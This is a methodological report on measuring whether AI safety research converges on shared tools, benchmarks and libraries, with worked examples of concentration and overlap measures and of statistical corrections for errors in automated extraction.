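| Both | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The subfields share the library in two of the three cases and not in the other, with exactly the same papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled each paper twice, once with only the categories of its own field and once with the combined safety and ethics categories. With separate lists, no safety paper could receive an ethics category, so only the combined list could show overlap between the fields. With Roytburg and Miller's keywords, a single word can make a paper mixed. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, although the two words often refer to similar work.

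Grouping papers by their text can also be circular. If several abstracts name the same tool, the program may group those papers partly for that reason. The subfields would then appear to use different tools because tool names helped define them. Removing tool names from the abstracts before grouping would reduce this problem.

Small subfields are hard to compare under any scheme. Silva found 761 papers mainly about interpretability, but only 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities and two on control (limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it tried to cause harm). With only two control papers, each one changes a tool's share by 50 percentage points. Silva's two models put 85% of papers in the same broader group of subfields, so counting by group is probably more reliable.

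### What direct evidence there is

We found no study that extracts the names of tools, datasets or models from a corpus of AI safety papers, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from research on related questions.

Chu and colleagues concluded that they could not directly measure which safety benchmarks researchers adopt because nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks papers use. They used citations and GitHub stars instead. For the benchmark papers, citations per day and stars per day had a rank correlation of only 0.47, so the most cited benchmarks are often not the most starred. Extracting benchmark names from full papers and judging whether the authors ran those benchmarks could supply that record. Even then, results from two papers that name the same benchmark may be based on different code, since only 39% of the benchmark papers came with code that worked without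 changes.

In the same study, Chu and colleagues checked 198 of Papers with Code's links to official repositories and found three errors. This suggests that its official links are mostly accurate, but it does not show how many links were missing.

Silva used the abstracts of safety papers to record their kinds of method and evidence. About 94% rely on automated metrics, 38% examine a model's internals and 21% design attacks. These figures show a shared style of research, but two papers that both rely on automated metrics may have no benchmark in common.

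Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network work together, appear almost only in the safety papers they studied and not in the ethics papers. They did not count how many papers used each method.

Using the study's corpus may be the quickest way to get a direct count. The annotated list of papers is public, and the researchers obtained the full text of all but 19 of the 3,555 safety and ethics papers. Someone could run an existing recogniser on the 1,780 safety papers and check a sample by hand, which would also provide the first accuracy figures for such a program on AI safety texts.

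## Measuring convergence, and how extraction errors distort it

Once a project has a table of which papers use which tools, it needs a measure of convergence that it can compare from year to year. The usual measures capture different aspects of convergence, so one can show a field converging when another doesn't. Extraction errors also raise some of these measures and lower others.

### Measures of concentration

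Suppose 100 papers each use one library, with 50 using A, 30 using B and 20 using C. The simplest measure of convergence is the share of the most used library, which is 50%. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how the other papers are split. If everyone who used B or C wrote their own library instead, A's share would still be 50%.

The concentration index uses every tool's share *p*:

index = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

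This value, 0.38, is the probability that two papers picked at random, with replacement, use the same tool. Since 1/0.38 ≈ 2.6, the field is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equally popular tools.

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess which tool a paper uses:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …) = 1.03.

Entropy falls as a field converges, and it is 0 when every paper uses the same tool. Rare tools affect entropy more than they affect the index. Dividing *H* by the logarithm of the number of tools gives Pielou evenness, which is 1 when all tools are equally popular. Here the evenness is 1.03/ln 3, or 0.94.

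The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, shows how unequal the tools' numbers of users are. If there are *m* tools and tool *i* has *x*ᵢ users,

*G* = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*m* × Σ*x*ᵢ),

where the upper sum covers every pair of tools in both orders. The differences between A, B and C are 20, 10 and 30, and each counts twice, so *G* = 120/(2 × 3 × 100) = 0.20. This comes out too low when there are few tools, so researchers often multiply it by *m*/(*m* − 1), which gives 0.30 here.

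The Gini coefficient is a popular but poor measure of convergence. It is 0 when 100 papers use 100 different tools, because every tool has one user, and also 0 when all 100 papers use the same tool, because there is no other tool to compare it with.

Most papers use several tools, which complicates all these measures. If every paper in a field used the same two tools, each would have half of the recorded uses and the index would be only 0.5, even though the papers had converged completely. Calculating the index separately for libraries, models and benchmarks is better. Where papers still use several tools of one type, researchers can count the pairs of papers that share at least one.

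### Measures of overlap

A field can be concentrated overall even if its subfields have little in common. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two subfields by dividing the number of tools that both use by the number that either uses. It ignores how many papers use each tool. Cosine similarity does take this into account:

cosine = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²),

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the numbers of papers in each subfield that use tool *i*. It is 1 when both subfields use every tool in the same proportions and 0 when they have no tool in common.

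Here is an invented example:

| Tool | Interpretability papers | Papers testing for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 70 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 25 | 25 |
| Inspect | 5 | 70 |

Both subfields use all three tools, so the Jaccard index is 1. The cosine is only 0.24, because the tool most papers use in one subfield is rare in the other. The cosine is the better measure of whether researchers could compare their results. The Jaccard index would show earlier that a tool had begun to spread from one subfield to another.

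### Concentration of datasets in machine learning

Nobody seems to have calculated these measures for tools in AI safety, but there are results for datasets in machine learning. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used Papers with Code records to test whether researchers were concentrating on certain datasets. They downloaded the records in June 2021 and grouped papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. The cleaned data covered 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks.

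They calculated the corrected Gini coefficient of dataset use for each task in each year from 2015 to 2020, leaving out a task in any year when it had fewer than ten papers. Their regression, which adjusted for the size and age of each task and for lasting differences between tasks, predicted a rise of 0.113 in the coefficient over the period. By 2020, the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, where its direction depended on how they set up the regression.

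Koch and colleagues also measured how often researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks. In the median task, borrowed datasets made up 57.8% of dataset use. The median was 71.9% for computer vision tasks and 27.4% for language tasks. Tracking borrowing is another way to measure overlap between subfields, with the advantage that it shows which subfield a shared dataset came from. The yearly data were too sparse to show whether borrowing had become more common.

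One reason to be careful with the result on concentration is that many of the linked papers may mention a dataset without using it. Papers with Code linked a paper to a dataset if the dataset's name appeared several times in the text. The team dropped links where the paper and the dataset had no task in common, but a paper that only criticises a dataset usually shares its task, so its link would usually remain.

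The site's coverage also changed. It included 38.9% of the papers published at ten leading conferences in 2015 and 68.8% of those published in 2020. The missing papers mostly had few citations. If such papers tend to use unusual datasets, including more of them over time would change the measured concentration even if researchers' habits stayed the same.

The Gini coefficient can rise without researchers using fewer datasets, because it also rises when people publish many new datasets that hardly anyone uses. The paper describes its result as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", but it also reports that researchers were creating new datasets and using them at lower rates. The team found the same trend with Pielou evenness, but this is weaker support than it seems because rare datasets affect that measure in much the same way.

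*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) also used Papers with Code and reported that the top 10% of language datasets had as many papers using them as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% had as many as the other 95%.

A more recent study found little sign of convergence. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on models that are trained on satellite images and similar data and that other researchers can adapt to tasks such as mapping floods. They used language models to extract the benchmarks from each paper, and an author checked the cases where two extraction passes disagreed. After merging different names for the same benchmark, they had 401 benchmarks and 1,046 evaluations.

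The three most popular benchmarks together account for only 10.6% of the evaluations, so the concentration index must be below 0.04. The Gini coefficient was 0.51 and had not risen steadily since 2023. That value might suggest moderate concentration, but it is much higher than the index because most benchmarks appear in only one or two papers, which makes even a modestly popular benchmark stand out.

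Corley and colleagues also calculated what share of each paper's benchmarks were among the ten most popular. The average was 27%, and 50 of 143 papers used none of the ten. This measure would work well for AI safety because it shows how many papers use none of the field's most popular benchmarks. But papers that name the same benchmark can use different test procedures. Two papers reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 for the same model on the same cashew plantation benchmark, without enough detail to show whether they had tested it the same way.

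### Convergence in wording

A project can also measure convergence without extracting tool names, by testing whether the text of papers becomes more similar over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did this with their safety and ethics papers, using the SentenceBERT network to compute an embedding vector for each title and abstract. For each year, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the safety papers and the ethics papers. They also compared each field's papers with the average vector of the other field.

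AI safety and AI ethics papers became more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed in recent years, since they can make scientific papers sound alike. Papers in both fields now also discuss language models more, which may be another reason. Neither explanation would mean that safety and ethics researchers had begun to use the same research tools.

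Text similarity can still help find papers on similar subjects, including those that describe a method without naming it. But abstracts seldom name libraries, so comparing them would miss most convergence on code. If text similarity rises while the overlap in tools stays flat, the papers may have come to share only topics or phrasing.

Other studies use smaller units than whole abstracts. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) picks out the most distinctive keywords in each paper and calculates a yearly Gini coefficient for how many papers share them. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Research Convergence in Interdisciplinary Teams Using Large Language Models*, compared 89 viewpoints that a language model extracted from 11 talks by a team working on water supply. Their method can follow a team's ideas before the team publishes anything,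 but it measures agreement within one group, not the habits of a field.

### What errors do to three tools

The papers that use A, B and C in the ratio 50:30:20 show how extraction errors change each measure. The table uses shares of recorded uses and the corrected Gini coefficient:

| What happens | Leader's share | Concentration index | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
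| A splits into two equal spellings | 0.30 | 0.255 | 1.38 | 0.10 |
| B and C merge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Recall is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B and C | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| The recogniser adds 25 false names, each in one paper | 0.40 | 0.245 | 1.97 | 0.74 |

Splitting A makes the field look more scattered and makes B rank first, while merging B and C makes the field look more concentrated. The index is 0.255 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, even though what researchers use hasn't changed. A measured trend can therefore depend on the matching rules, just as Mockus's correlation depended on how he linked repositories to papers.

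Uneven recall usually favours popular tools. In the example, the recogniser finds 45 papers that use A, 15 that use B and 10 that use C. A's share of the recorded uses rises to 64%, but its share of all 100 papers falls to 45%. Researchers have to say which share they report, because the error moves the two in opposite directions.

The last row corresponds to a precision of 0.80, about what SoFAIR's recogniser achieved in most of its tests. The false names lower the index by a third because they make the field look scattered. But they more than double the Gini coefficient, because A now has 50 times as many users as most of the other "tools". The Gini coefficient also changes in the wrong direction when B and C merge. The index and entropy show the same direction of change in every row, so they are safer choices for measuring convergence.

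If recall is the same for every tool, the shares and the index stay the same on average. Imperfect recall still matters for a project that counts pairs of papers sharing a tool, because the recogniser has to find the tool in both papers. With recall of 0.7, this happens for only 0.7² = 49% of the pairs that really share it. In the three-tool example, the share of pairs with a tool in common would fall from 0.38 to about 0.19. If a newer recogniser raised recall to 0.8, it would find 64% of the pairs, and the number of recorded links between papers would grow by 31%.

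Errors in measuring overlap mostly involve rare tools. If five papers in a subfield use a library and the recogniser has an independent 0.7 probability of finding it in each, the subfield's list almost certainly includes it. But if two subfields use the same ten tools, and only one paper in each subfield uses each tool, on average 4.9 tools will appear on both lists and 9.1 on at least one. The Jaccard index would be about 0.54 instead of 1. Splitting one tool into several entries can also hide overlap completely. If interpretability papers write "lm-eval" and other papers write "LM Evaluation Harness", a program that treats these names as different tools will find no overlap.

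### When better recall looks like convergence

An error that stays the same every year does less harm to a trend than one that changes. If *p* is the true share of papers that use a tool,

observed share = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity),

with recall at paper level. The last term is the false positives among papers that do not use the tool.

Suppose 20% of papers use a library every year and specificity is always 0.99, but recall rises from 0.6 to 0.9:

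| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% |
| Correctly counted papers | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Wrongly counted papers | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8% | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.8% |
| Observed share | 12.8% | 18.8% |

The library's user base seems to have grown by almost half. Rising recall could even hide a decline. If the true share fell to 14% while recall rose in the same way, the observed share would still increase slightly, from 12.8% to 13.5%.

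Recall can rise for ordinary reasons. Authors may cite more carefully, or the library's developers may publish a paper and ask users to cite it. A project may run a newer recogniser on recent papers but not on old ones. The share of papers with LaTeX source may grow, so PDF conversion would damage fewer names. A recogniser may also work better on recent papers because its training texts come from the same years.

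The concentration index is safer here, but only if recall rises equally for all tools. If recall starts at 0.6 for tools A, B and C, then rises to 0.9 for A alone because A's developers have asked for citations, the index would rise from 0.38 to 0.44.

Constant errors also distort measured change. If recall and specificity stay constant, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1). At a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99, a real rise of ten percentage points would appear as 5.9 points. False positives are also a serious problem for rare tools. If only 1% of papers use a library, the same recall and specificity give an observed share of about 1.6%, and most of the counted papers do not use it.

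### Why a growing field seems to diversify

Even perfect extraction gives a misleading trend when the number of papers changes. The concentration index comes out too high in small samples, because the calculation compares papers with themselves as well as with each other. If someone picks two papers from a set of *n* and may pick the same one twice, that happens with probability 1/*n*, and a paper always matches itself. The rest of the time, the picks match with a probability equal to the true index. On average, the measured index is therefore

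1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × index = index + (1 − index)/*n*.

This assumes that each paper uses one tool and that the papers are independent. For a true index of 0.05, the measured value is on average 0.0975 with 20 papers but only 0.052 with 400. If a field grew from 20 papers to 400, its measured concentration would fall by almost half, even if its researchers still chose tools in the same proportions. AI safety has grown fast enough for this to matter, especially in its smaller subfields. Low recall adds to the problem, because *n* includes only the papers in which the recogniser found a tool.

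A project can avoid this bias by comparing each paper only with other papers, never with itself. If *x*ᵢ of the *n* papers use tool *i*, the formula becomes Σ*x*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)). The project can also draw the same number of papers at random from every year, calculate the measure and repeat this many times, which works for the other measures too. Neither method corrects for having many papers from one laboratory with its own library, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of papers.

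The Gini coefficient tends to change in the opposite direction from the index as a field grows. Suppose half of all papers use library A and every other paper uses a library of its own. With ten papers, A has five users and five libraries have one each, giving a corrected coefficient of 0.40. With 100 papers, A has 50 users and 50 libraries have one each, giving 0.49. The field would appear to be converging when measured by the Gini coefficient, but diversifying when measured by the index.

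The results from Papers with Code also vary with task size. With all years combined, the median Gini coefficient was 0.72 for the 133 largest tasks and 0.65 for all 269 main tasks. Adding subtasks, whose median size was seven papers, lowered it to 0.48. Koch and colleagues advise against interpreting the last figure because the coefficient is biased in small samples. They included task size in their regression for similar reasons, so the growth of the field probably does not explain all of the rise they found.

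### Comparing AI safety with machine learning at large

Some convergence in AI safety comes from changes in machine learning as a whole. For example, nearly every safety paper might use PyTorch because most machine-learning researchers do. A project therefore needs to calculate the same measure for machine-learning papers outside AI safety, as a baseline.

Suppose PyTorch's share rises from 60% to 85% among safety papers and from 62% to 86% among other machine-learning papers. Both shares rose by almost the same amount, so there is no sign of convergence specific to safety. If LM Evaluation Harness rose from 5% to 25% among safety papers but only from 5% to 10% among the others, the extra 15 points would be much better evidence that safety researchers are adopting a common tool.

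Measures of overlap need the baseline just as much. Interpretability and red teaming might have a high cosine similarity only because both use PyTorch and Llama models. If two unrelated areas of machine learning overlap as much, the result shows little about links between the safety subfields. The same comparison would help with text similarity, because if AI writing tools make all papers sound alike, safety papers should also become more similar to papers on unrelated subjects.

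To make the comparison fair, a project should run the same extraction program on both groups and draw equally large samples from each year. If a newer recogniser raises recall in both groups, the false rise from 12.8% to 18.8% will appear in both, and the project can recognise it as an error. The comparison will not expose the error if recall changes only for safety papers, for example because the developers have added TransformerLens and similar names to a dictionary. A change in which papers count as AI safety could also affect only one group.

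In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024, in five subfields that include computer vision and natural language processing. This collection could be a starting point for a baseline, but the study compares citations, authors and collaboration, not tools. Someone would still have to obtain the full texts, extract the tool names and remove the safety papers.

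A better baseline for specialised tools would be specialised tools in another young field, not machine learning at large. Hardly anyone outside interpretability has a reason to use TransformerLens, so its share elsewhere will stay close to zero whatever happens in AI safety. The work on satellite images suggests that young fields do not always converge as they grow, since the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

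## Checking and correcting the counts

People have to read some of the papers themselves to find out how far off a program's counts are. A few hundred papers are enough to estimate the program's recall and specificity, use those estimates to correct the observed share of papers that use a common tool, and put an error range on the corrected share.

### Working back to the true share

Rearranging the earlier formula for the observed share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

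true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

In the earlier example of a false trend, 20% of papers used a library in both periods, but rising recall pushed the observed share from 12.8% to 18.8%. Specificity was 0.99 throughout, so the correction gives

early: (0.128 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.118/0.59 = 20%,

later: (0.188 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.178/0.89 = 20%.

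The correction can also be tiny. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a scan for security flaws in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. In a hand-checked set of 200, the classifier caught 52 of the 63 flawed skills and cleared 129 of the 137 harmless ones. The correction raised the estimated share of flawed skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out.

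For rare tools, the corrected share depends heavily on the specificity estimate. In the earlier example of a library that 1% of papers use, the observed share was about 1.6%. If someone estimates the program's specificity as 0.98 when it is really 0.99, the corrected share is −0.7%. The formula gives a negative share whenever the observed share is below the assumed false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. Even with good estimates, the error range can be too narrow. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) with a true share of 1% and a specificity of 0.99, the 95% intervals contained the true share only 90% or 91% of the time.

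*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) avoids this problem in a search for pregnancies in police crash reports, where only about one report in a thousand is a true case. It applies the correction only within a group of reports where cases are far more common. A project counting tools could first select the papers that contain any known spelling of the tool's name, then apply the correction only to those papers.

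No correction can help if the program finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on AI agents that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. It also warns against mixing units. For a count of papers, the formula needs paper-level recall rather than the mention-level scores that most recogniser papers publish.

### A numerical example

Suppose a corpus has 4,000 papers from the early period, and readers check 400 of them at random. They find that 80 use the library. The program had marked 48 of those 80 as using it, along with 3 of the other 320. It also marked 12.8% of the 3,600 unread papers.

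The simplest estimate ignores the program. The readers found 80 users in 400 papers, or 20%, with a 95% interval of ±3.9 percentage points.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also gives 20%, but its recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a small sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Their subject is language models that grade other models' answers, but the arithmetic is the same:

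variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* + *s* − 1)².

Here *p* is the observed share among the *n* unread papers, *θ* is the corrected share, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity. The readers found *m*₁ users and *m*₀ non-users. The interval is ±4.3 points, which is wider than the one from the 400 hand-read papers alone. The correction uses those papers only to estimate the error rates and ignores how many users they contain. It also divides the variance by (0.59)², which nearly triples it.

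Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same papers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the program's average over the unread papers and subtract its average error on the hand-read ones:

estimate = average prediction (unread) − average of (prediction − truth) (hand-read).

The program marked 51 of the 400 hand-read papers when the true number was 80, so its average error was −29/400, or −7.25 points. The estimate is 12.8 + 7.25 = 20.05%. The interval is

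±1.96 × √(variance of (prediction − truth)/*m* + variance of predictions/*n*),

where *m* is the number of hand-read papers. This gives ±3.0 points. The table compares the methods, with the same numbers of papers in both periods:

| Method | Early (recall 0.6) | Later (recall 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-read papers alone | ±3.9 points | ±3.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.3 | ±2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.0 | ±2.1 |
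| The same, with a tuned weight | ±2.9 | ±2.0 |

Without the program, readers would have to check about 670 papers in the early period and 1,430 in the later one to match prediction-powered inference. The last row is a variant called PPI++, which gives the program's predictions less weight when they are poor. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, as it does in this example.

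Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on six scientific problems, where it needed 15% to 60% fewer hand labels than the usual approach. For example, it needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. Treating the predictions as true gave intervals that missed the right answer in every case.

The method works however accurate the program is, but it assumes that the hand-read papers are a random sample of the corpus and that nobody used them to train the program. If the developers trained the program on those 400 papers, its errors there would be unusually small and the estimate would stay too close to the raw count.

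A project can correct the concentration index on the same principle. It calculates the index for the hand-read papers from both the readers' table and the program's, subtracts the program's result from the readers', and adds the difference to the program's index for the unread papers. This works only with the version of the index that excludes comparisons of a paper with itself, because the two groups of papers differ in size.

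### Reading some papers more often than others

A simple random sample contains mostly papers that don't use the tool in question. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets a project read the more informative papers more often. Every paper must have a known chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero. Each paper then gets a corrected value,

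corrected value = *g* + (*R*/*π*) × (*y* − *g*),

where *g* is the predicted label, *y* is the reader's label, *π* is the paper's chance of selection, and *R* is 1 if someone read it and 0 otherwise. An unread paper keeps its prediction.

Suppose the program did not mark a paper (*g* = 0), the paper had a 10% chance of selection, and the reader finds that it used the library. Its corrected value is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, because it represents itself and nine similar papers that nobody read. If a marked paper with a 50% chance of selection is a false positive, its corrected value is 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1, which offsets the 1 assigned to a similar unread paper. The average of all the corrected values estimates the true share.

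In the full method, a model trained on the hand labels produces *g* from the program's output and anything else known about each paper. The project trains the model on one part of the hand-read papers and applies it to another, so no paper's label affects the prediction for that paper. The corrected values can also go into a regression, for example to test whether use of a library rose when controlling for subfield.

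Egami and colleagues tested the method on collections of about 500 texts labelled by a language model, with 100 texts in each also labelled by hand. In a collection about misinformation, the model was right 77.6% of the time. The share estimated from its labels alone was off by 9 points, and fewer than 1% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true share. With the correction, 96% did, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using the hand labels alone. In a collection where the model was right only 61% of the time, adding its labels to the hand labels reduced the typical error by only 0.1 points. A poor program therefore doesn't make the corrected estimate worse, but it saves hardly any reading.

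### Why each group needs its own error rates

Measuring recall once and using it for every year can exaggerate a false rise. If someone applied the early recall of 0.6 to the later observed share of 18.8%, the corrected share would be 0.178/0.59, or 30%. This correction would increase the false rise from 6 points in the uncorrected counts to 10.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but one judge's raw grades made it look 12.7 points worse. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models made it look 33 points worse, with an interval far from zero. The judge was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Errors of this kind grow as recall + specificity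 − 1 shrinks, because the correction divides by that quantity.

Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the Rogan–Gladen formula then gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the difference, estimating it at about 15 points. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a method that gives a better-looking number.

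Lee and colleagues defend reusing error rates when a tool becomes more popular but the program's recall and specificity stay the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction then remains valid with an old hand-read sample, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a new one. This is correct, but recall for tool names can easily change between periods. A project would have to read papers from both periods to check that it hadn't, and those papers would also provide the data to estimate separate rates for each period. Fiedler shows that such a check can also mislead. On mathematics questions, the judges' accuracy did not differ detectably between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a false difference of 6 to 9 points.

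Subfields need separate rates for the same reason, since interpretability papers may name their libraries in the text while papers on dangerous capabilities may put them in an appendix. Each kind of tool also needs its own rate. If a recogniser finds most benchmarks but only half the libraries, correcting both counts by the average rate would make benchmarks look more popular than they are.

### Estimating what two programs both missed

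Capture–recapture, a method for counting wild animals, estimates the number of missed papers from the overlap between two searches. If program A finds *a* users of a library, program B finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same papers, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*.

The share of B's papers that A also found estimates A's recall. Suppose 100 papers use the library, A finds 70 of them and B finds 60, and their misses are independent. On average, they share 42 papers, which gives an estimate of 70 × 60/42 = 100, the true total.

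If 20 of the 100 papers name the library only in a table that the PDF parser drops, neither program can find them. Suppose A finds 70 of the other 80 papers and B finds 60. They now have 52.5 papers in common on average, so the estimated total is 70 × 60/52.5 = 80. The estimate omits the 20 papers, and A's recall appears to be 0.875 instead of 0.70. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) describes the general case, in which some items are much harder to find than the rest and both searchers therefore seem to have found nearly everything.

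*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) explains that lists may depend on each other either because the people making them communicate or because some items are easier than others for everyone to find. Two recognisers trained on Softcite have something like the first problem, and almost any two programs that read the same text have the second. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) explains that such positive dependence makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

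False positives raise the estimate. If A also marks 10 papers that don't use the library, and B marks none of them, the first example gives 80 × 60/42, or 114. Someone should therefore check both lists by hand before comparing them. It also helps to pair programs that work differently, such as one that recognises mentions in the text and one that searches import lines in linked code. Even these are not fully independent, because authors who release tidy code may also be more careful to name their tools.

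### When language models agree

Researchers often ask several language models the same question about a paper instead of reading it themselves. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested how far agreement between models can be trusted. They ran seven models, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five times each.

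In one task, the seven models extracted measurements and experimental conditions from 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others, and 4.4% were wrong every time. Repeating the extraction can therefore identify the unstable answers, but not the ones that are wrong every time.

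In another task, the models judged whether ten papers on brain organoids (small clusters of lab-grown brain tissue) met 23 reporting criteria. This is closer to asking whether a paper used a benchmark, because each answer is yes or no. Two reviewers with doctoral-level training judged the same papers. Where the reviewers agreed with each other, the models' majority answers matched theirs as follows:

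| Split among a model's five runs | Matched the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

Agreement with the reviewers fell to 65% when a single run dissented, so a split vote is a good reason to send a paper to a human reader. A majority vote of five different models matched the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of the same model.

Unanimity is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. About 7% of the unanimous answers were still wrong, and the test left out the 20.9% of judgements on which the reviewers themselves disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. A figure caption says that these results cover only "yes" answers, although the main text does not say this. If the caption is right, the results don't measure how often a unanimous "no" misses a real use, and recall depends on that rate.

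Different models may also share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on public benchmarks and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so agreement between better models isn't necessarily better evidence. A project can still use a panel of models as its extractor, but it needs human labels to estimate the panel's recall.

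Disagreement with a human label can also reveal a mistake in the label. When nearly all the models contradicted the reference data on the heart protein, Romanov and colleagues rechecked those data and found several mistakes.

### How many papers to read

If 2% of papers use a tool, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten that use it. If the program finds seven of those, its estimated recall is 0.70, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the corrected count could vary by more than a factor of two. Estimating a recall of 0.70 to within 0.10 takes about 80 papers that use the tool, which means reading about 4,000 random papers.

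Stratified sampling finds users with much less reading. The project sorts the papers into groups by how likely they are to use the tool, then reads a different fraction of each. Here is an invented corpus of 4,000 papers with 80 users:

| Group | Papers | Users | Papers read | Users found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the program | 60 | 52 | 60 | 52 |
| Unmarked, but with a hint of use | 140 | 22 | 140 | 22 |
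| No sign of the tool | 3,800 | 6 | 300 | 0.5 |

A hint might be an alternative spelling, a citation of the tool's paper or an import line in linked code. The readers still check 500 papers, but now find about 74 users instead of 10.

The last group limits how precisely the project can estimate the program's recall. If the 300 papers contain no users, the true share in that group could still be as high as 1%, or 38 papers, so recall could be anywhere from 0.46 (52/112) to 0.70 (52/74). Reading only the marked papers would be worse, because it would measure precision but not how many users the program missed.

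The same random sample of papers can be used for every tool if the reader lists all the tools in each paper. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with a package for the statistics language R that can help in planning the sample size.

No sample will give a separate recall estimate for every tool, because many are mentioned too rarely. In the coronavirus dataset that Druskat and colleagues audited, around half of the distinct names appeared only once. A project can estimate recall separately for its ten or so most important tools, then group the rest by kind and estimate one recall for each group.

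### An audit for an AI safety corpus

Suppose the corpus has 4,000 papers, 1,000 from each of two subfields in each of two periods. A workable audit would cover 1,000 of them. In each of the four groups, 150 papers would come from a simple random draw and another 100 from papers that the program marked or that contain a hint of one of the main tools. The project has to record each paper's overall chance of selection to combine the two draws using design-based supervised learning. If each paper takes half an hour to read and a second person rereads 200 of them, the audit would take 600 hours.

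Readers should work from the published PDF without seeing the program's output. Otherwise they may overlook what the program missed, and names that the parser lost would not count as misses. For each paper, they would record:

- every piece of software, dataset, model and method, in the paper's own words, with the exact version or checkpoint if given
- the entity each name refers to
- whether the authors used it, created it, studied it or only mentioned it
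- the laboratory, the subfields, and whether the paper fits a narrow and a broad definition of AI safety.

Druskat and colleagues' procedure is a good model for writing the labelling guidelines. They labelled a random batch, reviewed the labels they were least confident about, revised the guidelines, and repeated this until the guidelines stopped improving. They still agreed only moderately with each other on some questions. Every correction relies on the readers' labels being correct, so two people should settle the doubtful cases together.

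For a tool with a 20% share and the recall figures used above, the random draws alone would measure a change within one subfield to about ±6 points. The audit would detect a real rise of about nine points four times out of five. Detecting smaller changes that reliably would require more reading or a comparison that combines the subfields.

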